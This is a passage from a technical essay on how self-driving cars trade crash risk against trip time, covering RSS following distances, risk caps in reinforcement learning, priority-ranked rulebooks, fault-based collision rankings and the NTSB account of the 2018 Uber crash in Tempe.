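To apply the rules, the vehicle needs a definition of danger. Many emergency braking systems use the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) shows how this measure can fail. If one car travels at 10 metres a second and the car in front at 9.99, a gap of 3 centimetres gives a time to collision of three seconds, so a system that reacts at two seconds does nothing. RSS instead bases its definition on what would happen if the front car suddenly braked.

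### The safe following distance

In RSS, a gap is safe if the rear car can avoid a collision under the following assumptions. The front car brakes no harder than *b*(front). The rear car may accelerate at up to *a* during its response time ρ, and then brakes at *b*(rear) or harder until it stops. With *v* for speed, the smallest safe gap is:

gap = *v*(rear) × ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*(rear) + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*(rear)) − *v*(front)² / (2*b*(front))

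If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is the rear car's braking distance, and the last is the front car's.

If two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and at most 8 m/s² for the front car, the gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. A car at 20 m/s covers that distance in about two seconds, which matches the two-second rule of thumb for drivers.

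A situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than the safe distance. The proper response is to brake at 4 m/s² or harder after the response time, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stationary car in a dangerous situation must not set off. The front car has no duty to speed up when someone approaches from behind, because a car between two others could then have to brake and accelerate at the same time. The vehicle can therefore work out its proper response to each nearby car separately and follow the strictest.

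When two cars meet head-on in a narrow lane, both have to brake. If the same figures apply to each car, they need about 131 metres between them.

The proof that a car following these rules never hits the car in front works by induction:

1. The car sets off only when the gap is safe.
2. It cannot collide while the gap remains safe.
3. At the moment when the gap is about to become unsafe, it is still just large enough for the proper response to prevent a collision.
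4. That response ends with a safe gap or a stationary car, and the same reasoning then applies to the next danger.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, confirmed this with a computer-checked proof. They also proved that the formula gives the smallest safe gap, since any shorter gap makes a collision possible under the same assumptions. Their proofs cover movement along a lane, and they left sideways movement for later work.

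Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found a case in which the formula fails. Suppose the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at no more than 4 m/s². The formula compares only where the cars would stop, and it gives a required gap of zero because the rear car stops in a much shorter distance. But the rear car would hit the front one while both were still moving, unless it had started about 1.9 metres back. The proofs still hold, because they assume that the rear car brakes more weakly than the front one, but a car with good brakes needs the corrected formula when it follows a lorry with poor ones.

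### How the assumptions bring trip time back

The safe-distance formula contains no price on time, but its assumptions determine how much road each vehicle takes up. For cars 5 metres long, the number that can pass along a lane in an hour is 3,600 × speed / (gap + 5). At 20 metres a second, this gives:

| Assumptions | Gap (metres) | Vehicles an hour |
|---|---|---|
| As in the worked case | 40 | 1,590 |
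| Front car could stop instantly | 65 | 1,020 |
| Response time of 0.3 seconds | 34 | 1,840 |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 22 | 2,670 |

The shorter response time comes from a set of example values in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), which otherwise match the worked case.

Suppose the lane must carry 1,400 vehicles an hour. Under the original assumptions, they can travel at 20 metres a second. If every car had to allow for the one in front stopping instantly, traffic would have to slow to about 10.5 metres a second to carry the same number, and the journey would take nearly twice as long.

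If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, a rear car that started with exactly the 40-metre gap and made only the minimum response would hit it at about 6 metres a second. Designing for 10 m/s² would prevent that crash but lengthen the gap on every trip. A designer who picks 8 accepts some crash risk to save time, without having to state how much risk is acceptable for each minute saved.

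Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and want regulators to set the values. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) defends the approach by arguing that a car required never to hit the one in front would have to assume that the one in front could brake as hard as any vehicle in the world. Koopman and colleagues are less comfortable with the approach. They write that it "simply buries the problem" to choose a "worst" case that is only probably the worst.

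### Ice, hills and sensor errors

Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, funded the work by Koopman and colleagues and employed one of them, Weast. The researchers' main concern is that nobody knows the values in the formula exactly. The front car may have upgraded brakes or better tyres. The rear car may have wet brakes or be going downhill, and on a bend its tyres need some of their grip for steering. One car may brake on cleared tarmac while the other, slightly to one side, is on ice.

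By one calculation, a rear car travelling at 25 metres a second needs a safe gap of 48.6 metres if it can brake at 1 g (9.8 m/s²) and there is no limit on how hard the front car can brake. On ice, where the rear car can brake at only a twentieth of that rate, it needs 727 metres, and a lane would carry about 120 vehicles an hour. A vehicle that assumed icy-road braking in all weather would be useless on a dry day.

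Their solution is to divide driving conditions into many small sets, which they call micro operational design domains, and to prove safety within each. In one set for good road surfaces, the gap is 40.5 metres. The vehicle uses evidence to decide which set applies, so in near-freezing weather it would switch to an icy set before reaching a bridge. This makes the gaps practical, but the guarantee now depends on the probability that the vehicle has chosen the right set.

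RSS also assumes that the vehicle perceives its surroundings correctly, since a car that fails to detect a lorry cannot keep a safe distance from it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list sensing errors, hardware failures and software bugs among the causes of accidents that would remain under RSS. In 2017 they proposed using independent sensing systems and testing each on recorded data. If two systems each miss a dangerous object once in 30,000 hours, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. They estimate that demonstrating a rate of one death per billion hours by road testing alone would take about 30 billion miles. Waymo's driverless record covers less than 1 per cent of that distance. But fog or heavy rain can impair several sensors at once, and the systems would then fail together far more often than once in a billion hours.

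### Standards for the assumptions

The engineering standards body IEEE published a standard for such assumptions, IEEE 2846, in 2022. It lists, for a set of traffic scenarios, the minimum assumptions about other road users' foreseeable behaviour that a developer's safety model must take into account. IEEE's *ADS Behavioral Safety Working Group May 2026 Status Report* (2026) names eight voting companies, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia but not Mobileye. It also announces an amendment that, according to IEEE, adds lane changes and more types of road user. A separate 2025 guide helps developers choose values for their assumptions.

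The standard does much less than RSS. IEEE excludes perception and prediction errors from the standard's scope and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard covers only assumptions about motion and leaves further refinement to regulators or manufacturers. According to *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026), it does not prescribe how the automated vehicle itself should behave or set a procedure for checking conformity. Two vehicles that both conform to the standard may still be unsafe together.

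*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes how other standards cover different parts of the problem. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448 with hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate. UL 4600 provides a framework for arguing, with evidence, that an autonomous product is safe. A company that follows IEEE 2846 still has to decide how hard to assume the car in front might brake.

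### The frozen-robot problem

In a crowd, even modest assumptions about how people might move can leave a vehicle with no permissible path. Roboticists call this the frozen-robot problem. If pedestrians walk at 1 metre a second and might turn in any direction, then after two seconds each could be anywhere in a circle 4 metres across. If they start 4 metres apart, the circles touch, and a planner that must avoid every place a person could reach has no way between them. The vehicle has to stop, and it can't move again while people keep coming.

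People get through crowds because others make room for them. A planner that predicts each pedestrian's movements as though the vehicle were absent doesn't account for this. The same mistake can stop a car from changing lanes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject as over-cautious a rule that would let a car merge only if nobody else had to adjust their speed. Koopman and colleagues similarly argue that traffic would never move if the vehicle treated every parked car as certain to hide a child about to run out.

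*Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to learn from recorded traffic how much each road user contributes to avoiding a collision. The model gives the situation a safety score, which must not fall below zero, and limits how fast each driver may lower it. A driver approaching another from behind might have a stricter limit than the driver in front. If one driver's limit is loosened, another's must be tightened to match. As long as everyone keeps to their limit, the score does not fall below zero.

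This allows more movement than planning for the worst that everyone could do, but the guarantee depends on people who never agreed to the allocation. A pedestrian looking at a phone may not do their assigned share.

### Limits on expected harm, probability and worst cases

A designer who finds a worst-case limit too restrictive can place the limit on an average or a probability:

| Limit | Condition | Main weakness |
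|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | Average harm stays within a budget | Many small harms can count the same as one grave harm |
| Probability of harm | Chance of a collision stays below a cap | Treats all collisions alike unless each type has its own cap |
| Worst case | No collision is possible within the stated assumptions | Offers no guarantee if someone breaks the assumptions |

Constrained reinforcement learning limits the expected cost, where "cost" means harm, scored separately from the reward by the designer. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) gives the standard definition: find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost, usually discounted, is at most *d*. If every collision counts as 1 and ends the trip, and there is no discount, the expected cost equals the probability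 of a collision, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other.

A common way to train such a policy is to maximise:

reward − λ × (harm − *d*)

The algorithm raises λ, the weight on harm, when average harm exceeds the limit and lowers it when average harm is below the limit, so the designer doesn't have to choose λ. The variance problem remains because the algorithm still has to estimate average harm from samples. If the limit is one crash in a million trips, checking whether a policy complies takes millions of trips. Hazra and colleagues add that training often becomes unstable near the limit, and that too strong an incentive to stay well below it can produce a policy that never reaches its goal.

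*Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on a simulated four-lane motorway. In dense traffic, a standard learning method completed 58 per cent of its 20-second drives without a collision. The same method with a harm budget completed 62 per cent. Liu and colleagues' own system, which also simulates the consequences of its plans and can fall back on hand-written rules, completed 92 per cent. A planner that used only hand-written rules never crashed, but the comparison omits its reward, so it may have avoided collisions by driving more slowly.

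The way the researchers scored harm may partly explain the budget's poor result. They gave a collision 5 points, the same as leaving the lane, and added a continuous score for being near other vehicles, so a policy could offset a collision by keeping further from traffic at other times. Limiting collisions requires a separate budget for them.

### A probability cap at a junction

Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, applied a probability cap to a left turn at a junction without traffic lights. They first calculated, for every situation and action, the highest possible probability of completing the turn without a collision. The car could then choose only actions for which this exceeded 0.9999, and it learned which of them got it across fastest. If no action qualified, it took the safest one. They ran each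 policy 10,000 times:

| Traffic | Reward alone: collisions | Reward alone: steps | With cap: collisions | With cap: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian | 0.63% | 22.7 | 0 | 17.2 |
| One car | 0.20% | 14.8 | 0 | 22.4 |
| Both | 0.96% | 22.2 | 0 | 28.5 |

With one pedestrian, the capped policy was faster and safer, which suggests the reward-only policy had not learned the task well. In the other two cases, the capped policy was safer but slower. With both a car and a pedestrian, the cap added about 660 steps, or 23 crossings' worth of travel, for each collision it prevented, which is a very good tradeoff.

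The guarantee depends on the model of traffic, and the researchers assumed the car knew which way the other vehicle would turn. The cap on risk is also high by road standards. A risk of 1 in 10,000 at each of 20 junctions adds up to about 0.2 per cent for the trip, a thousand times the risk of the fast plan in the two-plan example.

### The two plans under a cap

If the cap is at least 2 crashes per million trips, the vehicle takes the fast plan. If the cap is lower but at least 1 per million, it takes the careful plan, and below 1 it must refuse the trip. If the designer allows random choices between the plans, tightening the cap from 2 to 1 per million gradually lengthens the average trip from 20 to 24 minutes. Each crash prevented then adds 4 million minutes of travel, which is the exchange rate at which the two plans tie and the value λ would settle at for any cap between 1 and 2 per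 million.

A cap on crash risk can select a plan that no weighting of risk against time would select. Suppose a third plan takes 22.5 minutes and has a crash risk of 1.5 in a million. It is on the safety–efficiency frontier, meaning that no other plan is at least as good on both risk and time and better on one. If a crash counts as 4 million minutes of travel, the fast and careful plans each total 28 minutes and the third totals 28.5. A lower weight on crashes favours the fast plan and a higher one favours the careful plan, so no weight selects the third. A cap of 1.5 in a million does select it, provided the designer has ruled out choosing between the other two plans by coin toss, which would be slightly quicker on average.

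Bouton and colleagues found something similar at their junction. They varied the penalties for a collision and for each step, but could not reach some of the combinations of safety and speed that the cap allowed. When they raised the collision penalty to 5, against a reward of 1 for crossing, the car stayed where it was. A frontier of this shape could explain why they missed those combinations, and so could imperfect training.

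A cap per trip is stricter on long trips. On a trip twice as long, a cap of 2 in a million would require the careful plan, but a passenger who booked it as two rides could have the fast plan on both. A cap per kilometre avoids this, but it may rule out a short stretch of difficult road on an otherwise very safe route.

A cap gives the vehicle no reason to reduce risk further once it has complied. With a cap of 3 in a million, it would choose the fast plan even if the careful plan took only one second longer. A designer can correct this by also keeping a penalty for crashes in the objective, so that the vehicle still takes the safer of two permitted plans when the delay is small.

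## Ranking the goals by priority

A designer can rank the goals by importance instead of assigning crashes a numerical penalty or capping their probability. Avoiding collisions might come first, keeping to the correct side of the road second and arriving quickly last. The vehicle compares two plans on the first goal and moves to the next only if they tie. This is a lexicographic order, named after the way a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and then by their second.

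### How a rulebook compares trajectories

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a more flexible version developed at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. Each rule *r* gives every trajectory *x* a number, *r*(*x*), which is 0 if the trajectory fully complies and larger the more badly it breaks the rule.

A rulebook is a finite set of rules with an order of priority, which can be partial. Of any two rules, one may outrank the other, they may have equal rank, or the designer may leave them unranked. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as two goals that a designer might not want to rank. The priorities among rules produce an order among trajectories:

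*x* is at least as good as *y* if, for every rule that *x* breaks more badly than *y* does, *x* breaks some higher-priority rule less badly than *y* does.

Censi and colleagues prove that this order never runs in a circle, with trajectory *x* better than *y*, *y* better than *z*, and *z* better than *x*. The order may leave some pairs of trajectories unranked. For example, if one trajectory passes too close to a parked car and another crosses a lane marking, neither is better if the designer has not ranked the two rules they break.

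The planner must eventually choose, so engineers add priorities until the order is complete. They can also combine rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, which again sets an exchange rate between them. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) does this for a car merging on a highway. Avoiding collisions comes first, followed by not forcing the vehicle behind to brake, keeping three-second gaps, and comfort. The comfort score is a weighted sum of harsh acceleration and sharp steering.

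A ranking makes decisions easier to explain than a long weighted sum does. If the chosen trajectory does worse than an alternative on one rule, the alternative must carry a risk of doing worse on some other rule that is not lower in priority. The company can name that rule when a regulator asks why the car acted as it did.

### Four ways past a blocked lane

Censi and colleagues illustrate the method with a car that finds an obstacle in its lane. It has four possible trajectories, and four rules apply. In this simplified version, 1 means that a trajectory breaks the rule:

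| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: drive up to the obstacle and stop | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| *b*: squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second |
| *c*: cross the lane boundary to leave room | 0 | 1 | 0 | Third |
| *d*: cross the boundary and take a wider path | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

Suppose getting past the obstacle has the highest priority and a short path the lowest. Lane keeping and clearance fall between them and are not ranked against each other. Trajectory *a* is worse than the other three, and *c* is better than *d* because it is shorter. The rulebook does not rank *b* against *c*, since each breaks a middle rule that the other obeys.

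Ranking the two middle rules determines the full order. If lane keeping ranks above clearance, the order from best to worst is *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*; if clearance ranks higher, it is *c*, *d*, *b*, *a*. When the team gave both rulebooks to the planner for its Renault Zoe test car, the car stayed inside its lane and close to a stationary vehicle under the first, and crossed the lane boundary under the second.

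Ranking the goals also allows exceptions without listing them individually. If avoiding collisions outranks obeying lane markings, the car may cross a double line to miss an obstacle. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) relates such violations to the legal defence of necessity, which a human driver might use after breaking a rule to prevent greater harm.

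### Why a rule needs a degree of violation

A rule that measures only whether it was broken stops guiding the car once the car has to break it. Censi and colleagues consider a 45 km/h speed limit. If any speed above the limit scores 1, a car that must exceed it briefly has no reason to slow down again. They suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess.

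The choice between those two measures can change which car ranks as worse. If the limit is 45 km/h, a car that does 90 km/h for 5 seconds breaks it for less time than one that does 50 km/h for 10 seconds. When time is multiplied by the speed above the limit, the faster car is worse, with a score of 5 × 45 = 225 against 10 × 5 = 50.

For collisions with people, the team proposes measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid an impact still brakes to soften it. Their rulebook forbids no trajectory outright, so it can still identify the least bad option when all of them end in a crash, whereas a hard constraint would reject them all.

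A strict ranking becomes more extreme when it measures how badly each rule is broken, rather than only whether it is broken. Options often tie on yes-or-no rules, which lets the lower rules affect the choice, but exact measurements seldom tie, so the lower rules rarely affect it. If the desired clearance is 1 metre and the lane allows 99 centimetres, a car that ranks clearance first will cross the line to gain the last centimetre.

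### Comparing rankings with human preferences

The 19 rules in the ScenicRules benchmark by Chang and colleagues could have more than 10³⁵ different priority orders. The researchers therefore sort the rules into groups and rank the groups. Rules on immediate safety come first, followed by keeping to the road and the correct side of it, promoting safe and smooth traffic, being predictable to others, and taking precautions against foreseeable risks. Progress towards the destination and passenger comfort come last.

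To score a simulated drive, they give each rule a weight of 2 to the power *m*, where *m* is the number of rules below it, and add up the weights of the rules the car broke. In a strict order of 19 rules, the top rule would have a weight of 262,144 and the other 18 would total 262,143, so breaking the top rule would count as worse than breaking all the others together. The weights don't depend on how badly a rule is broken, so a scrape adds as much as a fatal collision.

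Chang and colleagues compared their single fixed ranking with an existing set of human judgements, in which people picked the better trajectory from pairs in 92 traffic scenes. The ranking agreed with the group's preference on 80.9 per cent of pairs, nearly as often as the median annotator, who agreed with the group on about 84 per cent. A random forest, a standard machine-learning method trained on such judgements, reached 82.3 per cent.

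Agreement with the human judgements rose to about 86 per cent when the order of the groups could vary by scene, with immediate safety always first. The search chose each scene's order by this agreement, so the figure measures how closely a ranking can fit people's choices, not how well it would predict them in a new scene.

The comparison left out progress and comfort because of limits in the dataset. Chang and colleagues argue that including these two goals would not have lowered the agreement, since they rank lowest and matter only when the other rules tie. But this argument assumes that progress should rank lowest. The test provides no evidence about how much delay people would accept for a small gain in safety.

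The wording of the rules also affected the results. The original rule about keeping to the correct side of the road applied to the whole car. When the researchers applied it only to the car's centre point, 69 preferences changed and agreement fell to 79.0 per cent. Another variant used the direction the car was pointing, instead of its future path, to sort nearby vehicles into those in front, on the left and on the right. Only 23 preferences changed, but a different rule decided the comparison in 251 cases. In most of those cases, the preference stayed the same but the reason for it changed. This weakens the claim that a ranking explains a decision, because the stated reason can depend on a technical definition that few people would think important.

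### Why a strict ranking keeps the car parked

Censi and colleagues' definition compares complete trajectories, whose outcomes are known. On nearly every trip, both the fast plan and the careful plan end without a crash, so their trajectories tie on collisions and the fast one ranks higher. Before a trip, the vehicle has only probabilities, and ranking the plans first by their probability of collision puts the careful one ahead.

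If avoiding crashes is the top priority, the careful plan ranks above the fast one because it has 1 crash per million trips instead of 2. But refusing the trip ranks above both because it has no crash risk. Since every trip carries some risk, the car would never leave its parking place, even to take someone to hospital. The probability-of-arrival criterion had the opposite fault of ranking almost any trip above staying parked.

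Ranking plans by their worst possible outcome does not help. The fast and careful plans tie, because either could end in a serious crash, and refusing to drive still ranks above both.

If the car can't refuse the trip, this ranking makes it crawl. Suppose that halving the speed also halves the risk. Slowing a 24-minute trip to 48 minutes would then cut the crash risk from 1 in a million to 0.5 in a million, and slowing it to 240 minutes would cut the risk to 0.1 in a million. The slower plan always ranks higher, so the best plan is to drive at the lowest speed at which the car can move. Going from 24 minutes to 240 adds 240 million minutes of travel, or about 456 years, for each crash prevented. Even slower trips rank higher still, although they add more travel time for each crash prevented.

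In a strict order, trip time is ranked but almost never affects the choice. The highway example is an exception because the merge has a fixed duration and end point, so the car cannot reduce its risk by taking longer.

Slowing down is not always safer, as an example in Wongpiromsarn's paper on trajectory evaluation illustrates. A car travelling at 15 metres a second approaches pedestrians on the pavement, 25 metres ahead. Some of them may take any slowing as a sign that the car is giving way, and step out. The collision score is the square of the impact speed, averaged over the possible outcomes:

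| Action | Chance of collision | Average collision score | Other rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 0.225 | None |
| Slow gently | 1% | 1.75 | Traffic flow |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | 0 | Traffic flow, comfort |
| Keep speed, move over 1 metre | 0 | 0 | Lane keeping |

Slowing gently makes a collision ten times as likely, and the lower impact speed offsets only a little of that increase. If the rulebook tolerates no collision risk and ranks lane keeping second, the car has to brake to a stop beside every group of pedestrians it passes.

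### Thresholds, tolerances and changing orders

Wongpiromsarn's remedy is to give each rule a threshold and count only the risk above it:

excess risk = max(risk − threshold, 0)

All plans below the threshold tie on that rule, so the choice among them depends on the lower-priority rules. If the threshold allows a 0.1 per cent chance of collision, the car in the pedestrian example keeps its speed. That risk, from passing one group of people, is 500 times the risk of the entire fast trip across the city, though the numbers are only illustrative.

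In the two-plan example, suppose crash risk ranks first, setting out ranks second and trip time ranks third. A threshold on crash risk then leads to the same choice as a cap at the same level. The two methods differ when every plan exceeds the limit, as may happen when a lorry cuts in at speed. No plan then satisfies the cap, but the rulebook still selects the plan that exceeds the threshold by the least.

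Like a cap, the threshold reintroduces a judgement about how to weigh time against risk. The trade-off is not constant, because reducing risk outranks any delay above the threshold but counts for nothing below it. With a threshold of 2 in a million, a plan with a risk of 2.01 in a million would be rejected in favour of the careful plan, even if the careful plan took all day. Wongpiromsarn's paper on optimal control explicitly treats all risks at or below the threshold as equally acceptable. That is reasonable if the permitted risk is so small that nobody exposed to it could fairly complain, but someone has to decide how small that is.

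The same decision arises in ethical proposals that rank kinds of harm. Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, sketches a scheme that divides injuries into about five classes, from death down to damage to replaceable property. The vehicle first tries to ensure that nobody dies, and turns to preventing disabilities once the chance of causing a death is "negligible". Kauppinen judges whether a risk is negligible by both its probability and the size of the harm. This is more sensible than using one fixed probability as the cutoff, but it moves the scheme closer to multiplying probability by harm.

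A designer could instead treat two plans as tied when their risks are close, but this can make the preferences run in a circle. Suppose the tolerance is 1 in a million and there are three plans:

| Plan | Minutes | Crashes per million trips |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 24 | 1.0 |
| Medium | 22 | 1.6 |
| Quick | 20 | 2.2 |

Medium ties with slow on risk and is faster, so it is better. Quick is better than medium for the same reason. But the risks of quick and slow differ by 1.2, more than the tolerance, so slow is better than quick. No plan is best, and the car's choice may depend on the order in which it compares them. A fixed threshold avoids this, as Wongpiromsarn proves. Rounding every risk to a whole number of crashes per million also avoids it, but then a tiny difference in risk can decide the choice if the two risks round to different numbers.

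The order of priority can also change with the situation. Chang and colleagues suggest that an ambulance on duty might rank progress above keeping to the correct side of the road, and that a car with weak brakes should give more priority to keeping its distance. These changes make sense, and the results by scene suggest that people judge scenes differently. But changing the order by scene does not settle when a taxi should set out. If progress outranks crash risk in some scenes, the car will accept any risk there, so the designer has to set a risk threshold and let progress rank first only below it.

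A limit on crash risk that depends on the delay is even closer to trading risk against time at a fixed rate. Suppose the car may accept a 1-in-a-million crash risk to avoid four minutes of waiting and a 2-in-a-million risk to avoid eight. In both cases, one crash counts the same as 4 million minutes of waiting.

Writing exceptions into each rule does not remove these judgements. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) translates rules with successive "unless" clauses into machine-usable logic. In its example, a care robot opens the curtains on request unless the user is undressed, but still opens them if the undressed user is "highly distressed". Someone has to define how much distress is enough, just as a driving rule with an exception for long delays would need a definition of "long".

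### Putting at-fault collisions first

Censi and colleagues also use a ranking to separate collisions the car would cause from those others would cause. In their test, the planner suddenly detects two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, both coming slowly towards the car. One is in the oncoming lane, where it belongs, and the other is in the car's own lane. The car is travelling at 9.5 m/s and can brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it will hit one of them.

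If all collisions count equally, the car swerves and hits the vehicle in the oncoming lane, because the longer path gives it more room to slow down. If avoiding at-fault collisions comes first, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle on the wrong side of the road. On the figures given, a car braking over the 12-metre gap would hit at about 4.1 metres a second. If swerving added a metre to the gap, the impact speed would fall to 3.4 metres a second and the car's kinetic energy would be about a third lower. Putting at-fault collisions first therefore means accepting a harder impact to keep the car from causing the crash.

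One good reason for this ranking is that people who drive correctly can count on the car not to swerve into them because of somebody else's mistake. Another is that it matches the promise in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety that the vehicle will never cause an accident. A company also has a less admirable reason to like it, since a crash that is someone else's fault is likely to cost it less.

Kauppinen gives a moral argument for taking responsibility into account. In the example, three students race home from a party and jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver can avoid them only by steering onto a footpath, where one man is walking back to work. Kauppinen argues that the driver should not swerve, even though three lives are at risk instead of one, because the students chose to create the danger and the man did not. They do not deserve to be hurt, but it would be unfair to make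 him suffer for their choice.

Kauppinen's next case shows why legal fault is a poor guide to this kind of fairness. Three marathon runners follow a misleading sign and jump over a barrier onto an open road, reasonably believing it is closed to traffic. They have caused the danger but are not morally responsible for it, so the driver should steer towards the one bystander and put fewer lives at risk. To treat the runners and the students differently, a vehicle would have to determine what they could reasonably have foreseen, which Kauppinen thinks is beyond present and near-future systems. Similarly, the driver on the wrong side of the road might be drunk or might have followed a misplaced sign, and any children in the back seat would not be responsible in either case.

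Kauppinen treats this inability as a reason to restrict automated driving where vehicles interact a lot with people, though one to weigh against the lives automation may save overall. This reason seems weak if automation prevents many crashes, since human drivers with a second to react will often misjudge responsibility too.

A strict at-fault ranking also leaves out how serious the harm is. Suppose someone runs into the road against a red light, and the car can miss them only by scraping a vehicle in the next lane. If avoiding any at-fault collision takes priority over avoiding any collision caused by others, the car should hit the person. Few people would defend that result, and it does not follow from Kauppinen's argument, which is about who should bear an unavoidable serious risk.

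A better ranking would compare the severity of harm first, in broad classes, and consider fault only when two options fall in the same class. The car in the test might still stay in its lane, because both impacts are fairly slow, but it would scrape the other vehicle to save the pedestrian. The width of the classes determines how much extra harm the car may do to someone at fault to spare someone who is not. Censi and colleagues want regulation, developed after an informed public debate, to set the priorities that concern safety and liability, rather than leaving those choices to engineers. Manufacturers would decide the rest.

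## Smooth driving against readiness to brake

An automated vehicle often has to choose whether to brake before it can tell whether a danger is real. *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* (Templeton, 2018) gives the example of a cluster of lidar points about five feet high, which could be a pedestrian or a swirl of leaves. Braking hard for leaves is a false alarm, which jolts the passengers and may cause the driver behind to hit the car. Failing to brake for a pedestrian is a missed hazard. Cars that brake on weaker evidence miss fewer hazards but make more false alarms.

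### How sure the car has to be

Suppose the car's software estimates the probability *p* that it will hit an object unless it brakes hard. Missing a real hazard has an average cost of *M*, and a needless hard stop has a cost of *F*. Braking has the lower expected cost when:

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

The car should therefore brake when *p* exceeds its braking threshold, *F*/(*F* + *M*). Passengers' discomfort is part of *F*, so a designer who gives comfort more weight raises the threshold.

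Some invented numbers show how far it can move. Over a million kilometres, a car meets 100 real hazards and a great many harmless objects. Engineers can choose among three settings:

| Setting | Real hazards missed | Needless hard stops |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 1 | 10,000 |
| Middle | 3 | 2,000 |
| Reluctant | 10 | 250 |

If one missed hazard in 100 leads to a serious crash, and a crash counts as 4 million minutes of travel, each missed hazard counts as 40,000 minutes. If one needless stop in a million causes a serious rear-end crash, that risk adds 4 minutes to the cost of every needless stop. The designer then adds a comfort weight for the jolt. The total costs, in minutes, are:

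| Comfort weight per needless stop | Sensitive | Middle | Reluctant | Braking threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 90,000 | 130,000 | 401,250 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 16 minutes | 240,000 | 160,000 | 405,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 196 minutes | 2,040,000 | 520,000 | 450,000 | 1 in 200 |

As the comfort weight rises, the best setting changes from sensitive to middle to reluctant. Moving from sensitive to reluctant raises serious crashes from 0.02 to 0.10 per million kilometres. Hardly anyone would say that a jolt is as bad as losing three hours, but a team that adjusts its weights until the ride feels right may never calculate how much lost time those weights treat as equal to a jolt.

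Needless stops are uncomfortable and can also cause rear-end crashes. If a driver is following so closely that a rear-end crash is ten times as likely, the three settings lead to 0.11, 0.05 and 0.10 serious crashes per million kilometres, so the middle setting is the safest even if comfort is ignored. Templeton suggests making the threshold depend on whether anyone is close behind, which a car with sensors on every side should be able to judge better than a person.

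The car can also slow gently while it gathers more evidence. A false alarm then does much less harm, so the car can respond to weaker evidence. This works only if the car starts slowing early enough.

### The crash in Tempe, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV driven by Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes without assigning legal blame. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

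| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | System's label for the pedestrian | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
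| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path; too late to steer around; the system holds back from braking |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | The system sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 | – | The operator takes the steering wheel |

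The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before the impact, but only because the system was preparing for a right turn at the next junction.

The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time, but the software did not predict that she would cross the road. Whenever it changed her label, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object. It predicted that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along the lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only after continuously labelling the person as a pedestrian, and it never gave her that label.

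The radar first detected her when she was about 107 metres away. Steady braking at less than 2 m/s² would have stopped the car before it reached her. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car would have needed to brake at about 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. It would have needed to brake hard only because the software recognised the danger so late.

### A second without braking

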